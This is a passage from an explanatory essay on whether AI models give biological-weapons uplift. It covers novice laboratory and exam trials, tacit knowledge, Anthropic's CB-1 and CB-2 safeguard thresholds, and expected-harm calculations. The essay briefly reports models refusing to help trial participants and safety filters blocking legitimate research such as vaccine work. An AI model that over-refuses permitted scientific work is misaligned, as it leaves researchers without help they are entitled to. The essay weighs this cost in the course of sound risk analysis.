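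One of the eight task sets, a long virology problem, showed no uplift. It is the most useful one for judging help that is available elsewhere, because the researchers gave both groups the scientific paper that contained the key method. The control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. Much of AI's value in the other tasks probably came from finding the right information, so it had less to add once everyone had the paper. The evidence is weak, since the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it suggests that a control group will do much better if someone has already found and organized the relevant sources for it.

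### Why the laboratory result was different

Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models as Hong and colleagues, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain much of the gap between their results. Differences between the tasks probably explain more of it.

A model can often answer an exam question by itself. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 0.25 on average, while models alone scored 0.49, so these novices could have done better by copying the model's answers. They couldn't do this in a laboratory, where someone has to measure liquids, keep cells free of contamination and notice when the cells look unhealthy. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because these skills are easier to learn by watching. Four in ten participants in the AI group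 never uploaded a picture to a model.

Every stage of a laboratory project has to work. If a model helps people with the cell task but gives wrong advice about assembling DNA, few will complete the whole sequence. Graders give a written plan credit for its good parts and may overlook a mistake that would ruin the experiment. Novices would struggle to notice such mistakes. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

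Biologists often call skills that are hard to put into words "tacit knowledge", and some people see them as the main protection against amateurs. The trials give this view mixed support. Over half of the novices without AI completed the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it normally requires a teacher. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, even with every material provided. SecureBio's scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so it is unwise to rely on people not having them.

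Laboratory trials can also underestimate a model. Righetti points out that they measure both what AI can do and how well people use it, which may take months to learn. His participants had four hours of training, but those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at the cell task, so it isn't clear that more practice would have helped.

### From evidence to safeguards

Anthropic gave Opus 4 its stricter protections before the laboratory trial began, while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was well below the danger threshold, and it could no longer show this with confidence. The protections included filters aimed at long, detailed help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic expected some of the protections to block legitimate questions, and said it might relax them if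 the model turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

This approach requires proof that a model is safe, which makes a big difference when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a company's threshold is a doubling of novices' success. The laboratory trial neither showed that the models of 2025 had reached that threshold nor ruled it out. A company that requires proof of safety before removing safeguards would therefore have kept them, while one that requires proof of danger before adding them would have added none.

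Anthropic now calls its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1. Its higher threshold, CB-2, is for replacing the specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as reaching CB-1 too, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

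Judgments about new weapons rest on different evidence. Trials with novices provide little information about whether a model could replace a leading scientist. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because there are few experts to recruit and success is hard to define when the goal is something nobody has made before. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's decision about an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, relied mostly on testers finding the model's strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. This is reasonable evidence if the testers are good at getting the most out of the model, but they could also miss an ability it has. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agreed with Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

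Developers used to be able to settle many of these cases with little effort by running automated tests. If a model did worse than experts on a biology exam, its developer could argue that it was not yet dangerous. But models now beat experts on most such exams. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the questions are no longer informative, though some of the harder ones still are.

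Trials with people are too slow to replace the quicker tests that developers apply to every model. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open models.

Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose using past trials to work out how a model's exam scores relate to the uplift it gives people, then predicting the uplift of new models from their scores. There are currently too few trials for this to work well. The nine results in their review use different tasks and scoring, and seven either omit the number of participants or had 30 or fewer participants or teams. The contrast between Zhang's results and Hong's also suggests that a formula based on computer tasks would be a poor guide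 to laboratory work.

### A small rise in a very rare event

Even a perfect trial would measure only one of the four numbers in the harm equation, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the damage is very large, an increase in that chance far too small for any trial to detect can still matter.

Suppose someone makes a serious attempt at a biological attack once every ten years, and a successful attack does $1 trillion of damage. Suppose also that AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. Expected damage rises from $1 billion a year to $1.5 billion. But a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Real attacks would succeed too rarely to reveal it either, about once every 670 years instead of once every 1,000.

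In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median rose to 0.7% when the researchers asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group completing the core tasks. So they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of such an outbreak. This makes sense, because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome, and the survey's definition of an outbreak also included laboratory accidents.

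An extra 0.4 percentage-point chance of 100,000 deaths in a single year adds 400 expected deaths that year. However, the forecasters were very unsure. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

This uncertainty is the main objection to basing decisions on such calculations. If the imagined damage is large enough, almost any probability can seem to justify a restriction, even one that keeps thousands of scientists from getting help with vaccines. In the $1 trillion example, the AI adds $500 million a year to the expected damage, which would justify quite expensive safeguards. But if a serious attempt happens only once in 1,000 years, the AI adds $5 million a year, and a filter that wastes many researchers' time could easily cost more than that.

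Uplift trials can't show which of these attempt rates is closer to the truth, because the researchers decide how many people try. Developers can see some of what their users ask for. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), Anthropic described five worrying cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. These cases can't be counted as attempted attacks, and they cover only one company's users. But they involved scientists, whereas the largest laboratory trial tested only novices.
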